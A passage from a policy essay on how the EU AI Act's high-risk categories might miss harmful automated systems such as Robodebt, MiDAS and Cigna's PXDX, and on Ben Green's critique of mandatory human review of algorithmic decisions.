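Annex III of the EU AI Act covers uses in areas such as hiring, education, policing, migration, credit scoring and public benefits. It expressly includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, the kind of work Robodebt and MiDAS did. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so both systems might have fallen outside the Act, however much harm they caused.

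Cigna's system probably wouldn't have been covered either. For health insurance, the annex lists assessing risk and setting prices, but not deciding whether to pay a claim. The veterans' program used AI, but choosing which suppliers' contracts to cancel isn't on the list. The credit-scoring category exempts fraud detection. Email sorters, ordinary refund bots and most coding agents fall outside the annex, and a system that only prepares material for a human decision might too, unless it profiles people.

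These categories are a reasonable way to avoid burdening trivial uses of AI, but they sort systems by purpose, and a coding agent that can delete a hospital's database has the same purpose as one that renames variables. They also don't account for volume. A million wrongly refused $40 refunds would cost customers $40 million without making the refund bot high-risk. The GDPR might not help those customers either, since refusing a $40 refund may not count as a significant effect.

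### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on their use and argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. His first objection was that people can't reliably do what such policies expect of them, and the experiments on complacency and rare errors largely support this. His second was that requiring oversight legitimizes flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm that nobody should trust with the decision, promise that a person will have the final say, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

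In the case of the veterans' contracts, Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output, but the department could defend using it by pointing to the reviews that followed. At Cigna, state laws required a doctor's review, but patients got only a letter with a doctor's signature. The signature may have been worse than none, because it implied that someone had considered their case.

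Green wants algorithms to be supervised. Before adopting one, an agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to examine the plan and reject it.

Defenders of mandatory review can reply that in most of these cases, review was absent or evaded. Australia's compliance officers did much more than approve a computer's answer. They contacted the recipient and got new evidence from employers, which a formula that divided annual income by 26 lacked. Michigan went back to having trained staff decide fraud cases. A legal duty to review can also be enforced. Because states required a real review, regulators could question whether PXDX complied. Without that requirement, Cigna could have issued the same denials without signatures.

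The reply is convincing about review that gathers evidence, but it doesn't justify a review requirement that a company can meet with a click. Green's demand for evidence would help distinguish the two kinds of review, and it needn't be expensive. Cigna already recorded how many PXDX cases each doctor handled per month, so a regulator could have asked for that spreadsheet and seen that one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Regulators could also require an insurer to plant valid claims among those marked for denial and report how many its doctors approved.

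Even reliable reviewers can't fix a rule that is wrong. An Australian officer who checked that the software had averaged each person's income correctly would still have approved unlawful debts. The Royal Commission recommended that the government give people a clear way to seek review and publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. If the government had published the averaging rule in 2015, a welfare lawyer could have spotted the problem before the department sent any letters.
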